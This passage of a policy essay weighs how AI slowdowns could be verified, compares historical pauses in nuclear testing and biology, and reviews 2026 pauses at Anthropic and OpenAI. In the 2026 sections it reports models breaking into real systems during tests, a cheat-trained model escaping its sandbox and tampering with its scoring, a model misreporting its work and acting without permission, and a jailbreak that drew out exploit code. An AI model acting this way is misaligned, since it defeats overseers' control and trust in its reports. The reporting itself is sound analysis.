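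Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, software examining satellite images found every data centre using more than 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and a cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

The next table compares how easy a hidden cluster is to find with how long the cluster would take to train a model, assuming each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

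| Hidden H100 chips | Chance of finding them | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Very low | 10 months | 79 years |
| 1,000 | Low | 1 month | 8 years |
| 10,000 | Good, unless the owner disguises the site | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | High, but not certain if the owner disguises the site | 7 hours | 1 month |

A hidden cluster also becomes more useful as methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, two years from now 10,000 chips could do in about a month what takes them ten months today.

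Inspectors would have a better chance of keeping new chips out of hidden clusters than existing ones, because they would have only a few suppliers to watch, including TSMC, ASML and the only three companies that make the special memory AI chips need. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would have to search only for chips made before the agreement began. Starting to track chips early would therefore leave fewer that nobody can ever find.

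### Two plans with different blind spots

The AI Futures Project's Plan A and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Plan S would ask inspectors to look for different things.

Plan A lets AI improve under supervision, so powerful chips keep running and inspectors have to know what the chips are being used for. It would convert ordinary data centres to inference only, using equipment such as network taps. Research would continue elsewhere in the open, where inspectors could read it instead of guessing at it from power use, but anyone running a hidden project could read it too.

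Koopmanschap and Barten report that the draft agreement for Plan S, which seeks a halt, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Countries would move their AI chips into monitored facilities, and the monitoring would apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. If inspectors couldn't verify what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

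| What inspectors must establish | Plan A | Plan S |
|---|---|---|
| Use of large data centres | They run only inference or open research | They do no forbidden training, or they are off |
| Progress of the best models | It stays below a cap that rises over time | Nobody trains above a fixed limit |
| Small clusters | Together they are too small to threaten the agreement | None above 16 H100s escapes monitoring |
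| New chips | They go to approved data centres | They go to monitored facilities, and factories that inspectors can't track stop production |

Plan S needs less new technology for the chips inspectors can find, because confirming that a machine is off is much easier than confirming that it is only answering customers' questions. But inspectors would have to find far smaller sites. A container with 100 chips could break the 10²⁴ limit in ten months, and inspectors would be unlikely to spot it by satellite. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on everyone else, so those methods wouldn't cover such a container either.

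Breaking the limit wouldn't immediately produce a dangerous model, because the limit leaves a margin, though better algorithms would gradually use it up.

Hidden chips also pose different risks under the two plans. Suppose a million chips are hidden today and every new chip goes to a monitored site. If the world's compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, as Plan A's continued construction might allow, the hidden share of that compute would fall from 5% to about 0.7% in two years. Supervised researchers would have far more compute than the cheat and might build better defences. Under Plan S the hidden share would shrink more slowly or not at all, and the cheat might be the only one still advancing. But Plan A's large stock of legal chips would be a much greater danger if the agreement collapsed, which is why the plan includes mutually assured compute destruction.

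### What could start now

The United States could check compliance with a domestic slowdown using people and records it already has or could organise within months. Companies can log their compute, and evaluators already work inside two of them. Congress could give those evaluators legal powers and protect employees who report violations. These checks would probably catch a large, sustained breach of a research cap, but they would be much less reliable for catching small breaches or deciding whether a particular experiment counted as safety research.

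Two rival governments could begin checking quickly if they were willing to accept very intrusive inspections. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could count chips, watch the doors and confirm that machines were off while engineers developed less disruptive methods. But most methods that would let chips keep working without exposing their owners' secrets still need years of development. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that near-term research and policy changes could make later agreements cheaper and ease fears about security. If governments need an agreement before that work is finished, they will have to reveal more secrets to each other or switch off more chips.

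## What happened when other technologies were slowed?

Governments and scientists have held back dangerous technologies before, usually with cruder ways of checking on one another than engineers are now building for AI. The history of nuclear testing shows that an informal halt can end in a rush to resume, and the history of biological weapons shows how much a country can get away with when nobody inspects. Two pauses in biology, one led by researchers and one imposed in a hurry, show that the success of a pause depends heavily on knowing which work to stop.

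### The nuclear test moratorium

On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did the same. It had just finished an intense series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. President Eisenhower complained about the timing and went ahead. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) describes how he added tests to the series to give the laboratories as much data as possible in case a halt followed. The United States then offered to stop for a year from 31 October while the three countries negotiated a permanent ban. The Soviet Union fitted 17 tests into September and October and held two more in the first days of November, which Eisenhower chose to overlook. An AI company that stockpiled training data before a pause would be preparing in much the same way.

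The halt in nuclear testing rested on public declarations, with no treaty and no inspectors. Its agreed term ran out at the end of 1959. Each side then considered itself free to test but held off until the Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961. In *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), a broadcast address, President Kennedy said the Soviet Union had conducted more than 40 tests in two months.

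*Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, by Norris and Cochran, gives the total force of Soviet explosions for each year. A megaton is the force of a million tons of TNT. The table compares the first halt with a second, which Mikhail Gorbachev began in August 1985.

| First halt | Megatons | Second halt | Megatons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 6.2 | 1984 | 1.3 |
| 1958 (halt from November) | 16.2 | 1985 (halt from August) | 0.5 |
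| 1959 | 0 | 1986 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 1987 (tests resume) | 1.2 |
| 1961 (tests resume in September) | 86.4 | 1988 | 0.9 |
| 1962 | 133.8 | 1989 | 0.3 |

The first halt in nuclear testing looks a lot like an AI overhang. The explosions stopped, but according to The National Interest's *Russia's 57-Megaton Tsar Bomb*, Soviet scientists kept developing new weapons, and in July 1961 Khrushchev told them to resume testing. By then they had many of these weapons ready to test.

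The figures don't show that the halt led to more testing overall, though. Soviet megatonnage had roughly tripled in each of the two years before the halt. If that growth had continued uninterrupted, the Soviet Union would have passed the 220 megatons it tested in 1961 and 1962. Megatons are also a poor measure of what the scientists learned, since five bombs account for 127 of the 220.

Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing ended without a rush of tests. The United States never joined it, and Arms Control Today's *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019) reports that pressure from the Soviet military forced Gorbachev to allow tests again. The Soviet Union then carried out 23 tests in 1987, compared with 27 in 1984. By that time a treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya*, 2005). The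 limit stayed in force when the halt ended, so the Soviet Union couldn't lawfully have repeated the giant explosions of 1961. An AI pause might likewise end more safely if a looser limit were already in place and remained after the pause.

### Why the first halt collapsed

The negotiators never agreed on how to verify a permanent test ban. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that new American data then suggested the experts had badly underestimated how hard it was to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted more inspections, usually about 20 a year, while Khrushchev usually offered three and regarded any more as spying. The new data later turned out to be wrong.

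A technical mistake therefore helped spoil the negotiations, and the halt ended before anyone corrected it. Suspicion did damage even without evidence of cheating. In April 1961, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union had probably not tested in secret, but officials still worried that it might. Eisenhower had approved nuclear experiments that released less energy than a pound of TNT, which McDonnell thinks at least violated the spirit of the moratorium.

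The two countries were also quarrelling over Berlin. After a hostile summit in June 1961, Kennedy told congressional leaders that the main question was how to leave the talks while making the Soviets seem responsible. By then both governments were looking for a way out, so the lack of a treaty was only one cause of the collapse.

The testing halt also favoured the United States, which had better weapons and would probably keep its advantage if nobody tested. The Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin later gave this as the reason for resuming tests, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Chinese officials now say something similar about Amodei's plan. A country that expects a halt to keep it in second place has a good reason to prepare for when the halt ends.

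The rush did less harm to the United States than Kennedy had feared. He said that the new tests hadn't given the Soviet Union superiority, although a further series might if the Americans stood still. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks, but its scientists had put the series together so quickly that they learned little from it. Atmospheric tests didn't resume until late April 1962. Kennedy said his government had looked into keeping the laboratories on standby and found it impossible, because the best scientists wouldn't concentrate on an experiment that might never happen. He had a reason to say this, since he was defending a decision to test, but the slow restart supports his claim. AI companies should find it easier to speed up again after pacing, because pacing wouldn't have stopped their research.

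### The treaty of 1963

Kennedy refused to accept another halt to nuclear testing without inspections. In January 1963 he postponed underground tests while negotiations continued, but said the United States would stay ready to resume at any time (Kennedy, 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*). In June he promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. Two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty (The Foreign Service Journal, 2020).

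The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but negotiators reached agreement only by leaving out underground tests, which they couldn't check. The treaty greatly benefited public health by stopping the superpowers from spreading radioactive fallout over the world. It did much less to slow weapons development. By Norris and Cochran's figures, the Soviet Union conducted 494 of its 715 tests after the treaty, though these produced only 38 of its 285 megatons. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made weapons easier to develop by making underground tests routine. A limit on the size of AI training runs, which would leave most AI research untouched, could have a similar result.

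Even the part that governments could check caused disputes. Underground explosions sometimes leaked radioactive material across borders. *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (National Security Archive, 2013) describes a tacit "gentleman's agreement" under which the superpowers kept these incidents quiet. This protected the treaty from public quarrels, but it also kept the public from knowing how well either country was complying. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

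A much later halt, on nuclear testing, has lasted. In 1992 the US Senate voted 68 to 26 for a law that stopped American tests for nine months, set 1996 as the end of all testing and required the government to negotiate a ban, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, notes that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have all had declared moratoria since signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The treaty never came into force, so these countries have refrained from testing for three decades without a binding ban.

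An informal halt can therefore last. But this one came after the Cold War, when the United States had already carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests and had much less to learn from another test. The 1958 halt interrupted a technology that was still improving quickly, as AI is today.

### Biological weapons without inspectors

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it to. Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* recounts that Britain then proposed an international ban, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force from 1975, banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but didn't provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

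According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Soviet Union was massively expanding its programme when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. The Federation's page *Biopreparat* describes about forty facilities, with staff split roughly evenly between developing new weapons and developing cures. An inspector might have found it hard to tell the weapons work from the medical work. AI auditors would face the same difficulty in separating safety research from capabilities research.

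Secrecy made the programme more dangerous for people living near it. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat, because admitting the leak would have revealed the weapons. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The United States and Britain protested the following year, and Biopreparat helped to write a false reply. When Ken Alibek, one of its leaders, delivered the reply to the Soviet foreign ministry, a deputy minister said he already knew that none of it was true.

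The lack of inspections also meant nobody could prove that the cheating had stopped. Gorbachev tried to end the programme, but *The Soviet biological weapons program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) found that the United States and Britain never obtained clear evidence that he had succeeded.

The convention failed to stop a determined government with a promise, but it did not create the Soviet programme. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* points out that the Soviet Union already had biological weapons, because the earlier Geneva Protocol prohibited only their use. The Soviet Union might well have expanded the programme without a new treaty. The Americans had already decided to disarm, so the convention did not trick them into it.

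The United States could withstand the Soviet Union's cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that kept an AI agreement while its rival secretly built a far more capable system might have no comparable deterrent. But AI development is easier to monitor in one way, because training a frontier model takes a large data centre, whereas a laboratory can grow anthrax in the kind of equipment that makes vaccines.

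### The scientists who stopped themselves

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some of them worried that a gene for a toxin or for drug resistance might escape from a laboratory inside a living microbe. In April 1974, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, brought together a small group of leading researchers to decide what to do.

They proposed a temporary moratorium on only the most dangerous experiments. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, they also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines. The journal *Science* published their letter in July. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that the moratorium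 was "universally observed".

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and others, met at Asilomar in California. They sorted experiments by how dangerous they seemed and matched each group to a level of protection, from ordinary laboratory care to sealed rooms. For riskier work, they also wanted bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few kinds of experiment stayed off limits. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia credits the conference with leading to the NIH's 1976 guidelines, which the agency relaxed over the following years as the fears faded.

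So a short pause can end in workable rules. The organisers made this easier by stopping only a narrow list of experiments, naming the meeting that would decide what came next, and allowing some work to restart before every question was answered. Their approach is close to the series of decisions that Carlsmith prefers to one long pause. The episode also weakens Barnett's argument that a temporary pause will tend to become permanent, though the biologists never asked for the kind of proof he thinks AI developers would have to provide.

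Nobody can say whether the rules prevented a disaster. The feared microbes never appeared, even after the NIH relaxed its guidelines, so the danger may have been small from the start. If so, Asilomar shows that scientists can organise and end a pause, but not that such a pause can control a dangerous technology.

Money was also less of an obstacle in 1974 than it would be for AI. Some people already saw a business in the new methods, and *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between safety concerns and commercial hopes. But most of the researchers depended on public grants, which the NIH could withhold. The rules came under strain once laboratories began racing to clone the insulin gene. In 1977 *Science* reported that a team at the University of California, San Francisco had used a carrier for the gene that the NIH had not yet certified. The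 scientists said they had destroyed the results and started again. The breach was minor, but it happened within about a year of the guidelines, over a prize far smaller than the one AI companies are competing for.

### The pause on risky virus research

In 2014, the US government paused another kind of biology, gain-of-function research, with much less preparation. This research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the controversial kind makes viruses deadlier or better at spreading. Flu researchers had already stopped some of this work voluntarily in January 2012, after two teams made bird flu spread between ferrets. They announced a 60-day pause, but it lasted a year.

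In the summer of 2014, three accidents at federal laboratories came to light. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention might have been exposed to live anthrax, the same agency had shipped a flu sample contaminated with a dangerous strain, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but they made it hard to keep assuming that the best laboratories were safe. On 17 October, the White House stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily.

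The pause covered experiments that scientists could "reasonably" expect to make these viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. To decide whether the pause covered an experiment, somebody had to predict its result.

The definition was too broad at first, and it stopped useful safety work that resembled dangerous research. The NIH halted about twenty projects, including attempts to adapt the MERS virus to mice so that researchers could test vaccines and drugs in the animals. It released several of the projects within months, and about half eventually had permission to continue.

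The definition also left room for dispute about which experiments it covered. In 2016, the NIH decided that the pause didn't apply to experiments with bat coronaviruses that a nonprofit, EcoHealth Alliance, was funding in Wuhan. But it required the researchers to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021, the NIH told Congress that mice infected with one altered virus had become sicker than expected, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. EcoHealth disputed the second point. The NIH also said that the viruses in these experiments were too different from the one behind Covid-19 to have caused the pandemic. Scientists and politicians still argue over whether the work counted as gain-of-function research.

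A precise trigger such as tenfold growth is easier to apply than a prediction, but it relies on the people doing the experiment to report the result. An AI rule that depended on whether a new model was "significantly more capable" would be hard to apply and would also rely on developers to report their own results.

The pause lasted more than three years, until December 2017, when the government replaced it with a review of the riskiest proposals. Only a handful of projects ever went through this review. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause while officials wrote another policy. Starting quickly had saved little time because the government still had to work out which experiments it was worried about.

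There is little evidence that the pause itself made anyone less safe. It probably delayed some useful research, and it didn't apply to laboratories without US government funding. Nobody has shown that it prevented an accident either, though that would be very hard to show in such a small field.

### How much can these cases prove?

Four cases are too few to give a success rate, and choosing different ones would give a different impression. Successful restraint is also less well documented than failure, because historians have little to write about when a technology is never built. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists many technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons, including human cloning and geoengineering, which suggests that restraint is more common than the famous failures imply.

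Some of the slowdowns that caused no obvious catastrophe may still have done harm. Grace reports that US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. If a vaccine would have worked, the ban could have led to many preventable deaths.

The record can also make restraint look more successful than it was. If no one had defected from Biopreparat, the Biological Weapons Convention might have seemed to be working for years longer. People also sometimes give up a technology because it isn't very useful to them, which Grace acknowledges may be true of some weapons.

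The cases also differ from AI in who had to hold back and what it cost them:

| Case | Who had to hold back | Commercial value at the time | Could outsiders spot a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Three governments | Almost none | Yes in the atmosphere, often not underground |
| Biological weapons | Any government with suitable laboratories | Almost none for weapons | Rarely |
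| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small field of researchers | Small but growing | Often, because scientists wanted to publish |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | About twenty projects with US funding | Small | Usually, if the work had US funding |
| Frontier AI | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Close to $1 trillion of investment a year | Yes for large data centres, often not for how companies use them |

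The small number of frontier AI developers is encouraging. Three governments stopped nuclear testing for almost three years with no treaty and very little trust, and a short AI slowdown might need only a few more parties. A long slowdown would also have to cover many smaller developers.

The bigger difference is money. None of the four pauses required anyone to give up nearly as much income as AI companies expect to earn, so their success is weak evidence that those companies would comply with a pause. Pacing would reduce the loss because the companies could still sell their existing models.

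AI could also turn a short rush into a much larger advantage. Kennedy said Soviet scientists would need two or three years to analyse and build on the data from their 1961 tests, which gave the United States time to respond. AI systems that were already doing their own research might use the results of a two-month rush almost immediately.

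## What happened when AI work was held back in 2026?

Nuclear tests and virus research are only rough comparisons for AI, but there were some closer ones in 2026. The US government suspended two of Anthropic's models and limited the release of one of OpenAI's, and both companies stopped some of their own work for safety reasons. Each delay affected a single company, and most lasted only weeks.

Some of the delays held back only the release of a model, while others held back development. A company that can't release a model can still use it for research and train the next one, so only the delays to development had much chance of slowing progress at the frontier.

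| Case | Who decided | What it delayed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to Anthropic's training tasks, from April | Anthropic | Development | About a month |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | US government | Release | 19 days for Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.6, early summer | US government | Release | Unclear |
| OpenAI's training, summer | OpenAI | Development | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run |
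| Anthropic's riskier training, August | Anthropic | Development | Several weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | Release | Cancelled |
| Anthropic's next model, from November | Anthropic | Development | At least six weeks |

### The order against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos had fewer, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work.

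Three days later, Anthropic received a government order barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company cut off everyone because it couldn't reliably check its customers' nationality.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Many of them found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If those tests were sound, the order didn't keep this ability from anyone.

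The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

The suspension hurt some of the people trying to make software safer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology executives protested that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Many of them worked for companies that wanted the product back, but Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, also worried that the order gave companies using Mythos less time to find their own weaknesses before attackers had tools as good. A legal expert asked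 why any developer would voluntarily cooperate with government testing if it could lead to a sudden ban. Losing that cooperation could be the most lasting harm, because a slowdown would need companies to tell the government what their models can do.

Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had just lost its best product. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests. That wording leaves it unclear what officials thought was wrong.

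The government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) had to be to justify recalling a model. Anthropic later proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure. A scale like this might have prevented the order, or given the government a better argument for it.

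The order probably did little to slow development, since it didn't stop Anthropic from training new models. Taking the newest model away from foreign staff may have slowed some research, much as a waiting period would, but Anthropic gave no estimate of the slowdown in either of its statements.

### GPT-5.6 and the limits of a release rule

The government also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Nolan adds that officials thought the model had abilities similar to those that led to the Anthropic restrictions, and that OpenAI had to split the release into restricted tiers. It is unclear how long this delayed the full release.

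A rule about releases couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face hack, which happened during OpenAI's own testing and involved a prototype the company never meant to release.

### OpenAI's training pause

Immediately after the hack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then checked each type of work before letting it restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, with no restart date.

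OpenAI's second reason for caution came on 7 August, when it decided that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. The company had already promised to pause development at that level until it had better controls, so its response was at least partly planned. But OpenAI was also rewriting the policy, most of which dated from 2023.

OpenAI used at least part of the pause for safety work. It isolated risky work from the internet and expanded its monitoring. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first, which reduced the risk that the pause would stall the research it was meant to help.

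The company says the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives few figures. One is that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers. If all of a company's research needed 20% more compute, the same chips could do about a sixth less work. Under the square-root rule, research would be about 9% slower, a loss of four and a half weeks a year. The real loss is smaller because the monitoring covers only part of the work, but over a few years it could still exceed that from a two-week pause.

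OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). It limited the most advanced hacking features to a handful of partners (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). OpenAI reported that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and soon said it had overtaken Anthropic. OpenAI evidently remained one of the leading AI developers despite the pause.

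### Anthropic had paused too

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), when OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. It had also paused some hacking tests. Claude models had broken into real computer systems during such tests, and Anthropic wanted to add monitoring that could stop them in time.

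Both leading companies had therefore held back some training over the same summer, apparently without coordinating. That makes it harder to draw lessons from OpenAI's quick recovery, because its main rival hadn't been working at full speed either.

Anthropic had also slowed some work in the spring, before any of these accidents. It was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. In April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of them, and did not put those back until it had fixed them. Around the same time it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its old work.

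To see how the faulty tasks could affect a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's ordinary models didn't behave nearly as badly. The experiment suggests that the April freeze was worthwhile, but it used a much higher share of faulty tasks than the one in ten Anthropic had found.

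Even in this planned effort, Anthropic paid too little attention to tests run by outside organisations, and its models broke into real systems during those tests in the summer.

*GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) notes that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it disclosed its pauses. The launch may have come later than planned, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

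### The model OpenAI didn't release

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

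These faults appeared less than a month after OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as a significant step forward in alignment. The improvement didn't carry over reliably to the next model, whatever the company learned during its summer pause.

OpenAI canceled the release of a more capable model a day before its annual developer conference, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). But OpenAI said it would concentrate on the safety of future models, which it expected to be more capable still. A company loses less by skipping a model when a better one is coming, and skipping one doesn't necessarily slow development.

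### Anthropic's November measures

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights. He said the delay wasn't a response to an incident.

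*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security and related work, and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also between a sixth and a third of the four-to-eight-month lead over China that the AI Futures Project estimates. But Anthropic wouldn't lose all six weeks of progress. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out that the delay covers pretraining and not the rest of Anthropic's research.

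The company can also make up part of the delay, because a later training run can use better chips and methods. If these improved at the rates used earlier to estimate an overhang, the company's effective compute would grow by about 27% in six weeks. A training run that would have taken 90 days in November would take about 71 in January, so the company would make up 19 of the 42 days.

The second measure applies to every new Claude model that advances the frontier. For 14 days after training it, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei describes this as an experiment and a first small step towards the longer wait he wants the law to require.

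### A first trial, or too small to matter?

Häggström thought 14 days was grossly inadequate. He compared Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the only safe thing to do is stop.

Häggström is right that the 14-day wait is a weak way to gain time, but it could still be a useful trial. Anthropic can find out whether it can separate AI research from other uses of a model, how much its researchers miss the newest model, and whether testers discover anything important in two weeks. Legislators considering a longer wait would want those results, but they will learn little if Anthropic doesn't publish them or would have spent the first two weeks testing the model anyway.

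Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever others do, and supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause on its own. Firstpost reports that its co-founder Jared Kaplan said at the time that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors were "blazing ahead". The pretraining delay is a small exception to that policy.

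Roger Dearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic with rough numbers. He argues that stopping alone looks like a bad choice if Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well when it builds the most powerful AI first, and a 60% chance when a competitor does.

This leaves out the chance that stopping would persuade others to slow down. Suppose a joint slowdown had a 90% chance of going well. If Anthropic were certain to win the race by continuing, it should stop only if it had more than a two-thirds chance of persuading the others. If it had only an even chance of winning, continuing would have a 70% chance of going well, and more than a one-in-three chance of persuading them would be enough to justify stopping. The disagreement with Häggström is therefore partly about how competitors would react and partly about whether 80% is roughly right.

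Amodei expects competitors to follow good examples in what he calls a "Race to the Top". A company adopts a responsible practice, attracts staff because of it, and pressures others to copy it. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but thinks Anthropic's example is still woefully inadequate, and notes that the company speeds up the race to superintelligence while trying to improve everyone's behaviour. OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators within a day but only partly fulfilled it.

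Every party stood to gain from the restraint it chose. Both companies were reportedly preparing for trillion-dollar share offerings (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*) and wanted to look careful without losing customers to a better model. Amodei's own theory implies that looking responsible also helps with recruitment. Officials have interests too. Neil Chilson, a former Federal Trade Commission technologist, told Bloomberg Government that after the June order companies would spend their time "competing for political favors".

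### Did planning help?

The June order had the least visible preparation and the worst results. It took models away from defenders to deal with an ability that, on Anthropic's evidence, was already widely available, and it produced a narrow fix. Anthropic's spring freeze had a clearer purpose, set conditions for lifting the freeze, and uncovered real faults.

But Anthropic could choose what to freeze and when, whereas officials thought they were facing an emergency. Even a well-prepared government order might have gone badly if the evidence for it was weak. The companies' summer pauses fall in between, since accidents forced them to act but they knew their systems well enough to restart work piece by piece.

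Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called these pauses a good first step. He told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions, and that companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent accidents.

No competitor clearly gained a lasting lead from any of the delays. This is weak evidence about longer delays, because a delay of a few weeks is hard to distinguish from the ordinary delays in training and releasing models. There is also no good public evidence of how much Chinese companies caught up.

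The biggest gap in the record is what each company would have done otherwise. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would now use its compute for the later stages of training them, as it might have done anyway. OpenAI didn't fully explain how it used its chips during its two-week pause. If it moved them to other capabilities research, the pause slowed OpenAI less than it seemed to. Published compute records would help answer both questions. For the current delay, METR's staff inside Anthropic may be able to compare the January start with the company's earlier plans, if Anthropic lets them see those plans and report what they find.

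## Is it worth preparing to slow AI even if it never proves necessary?

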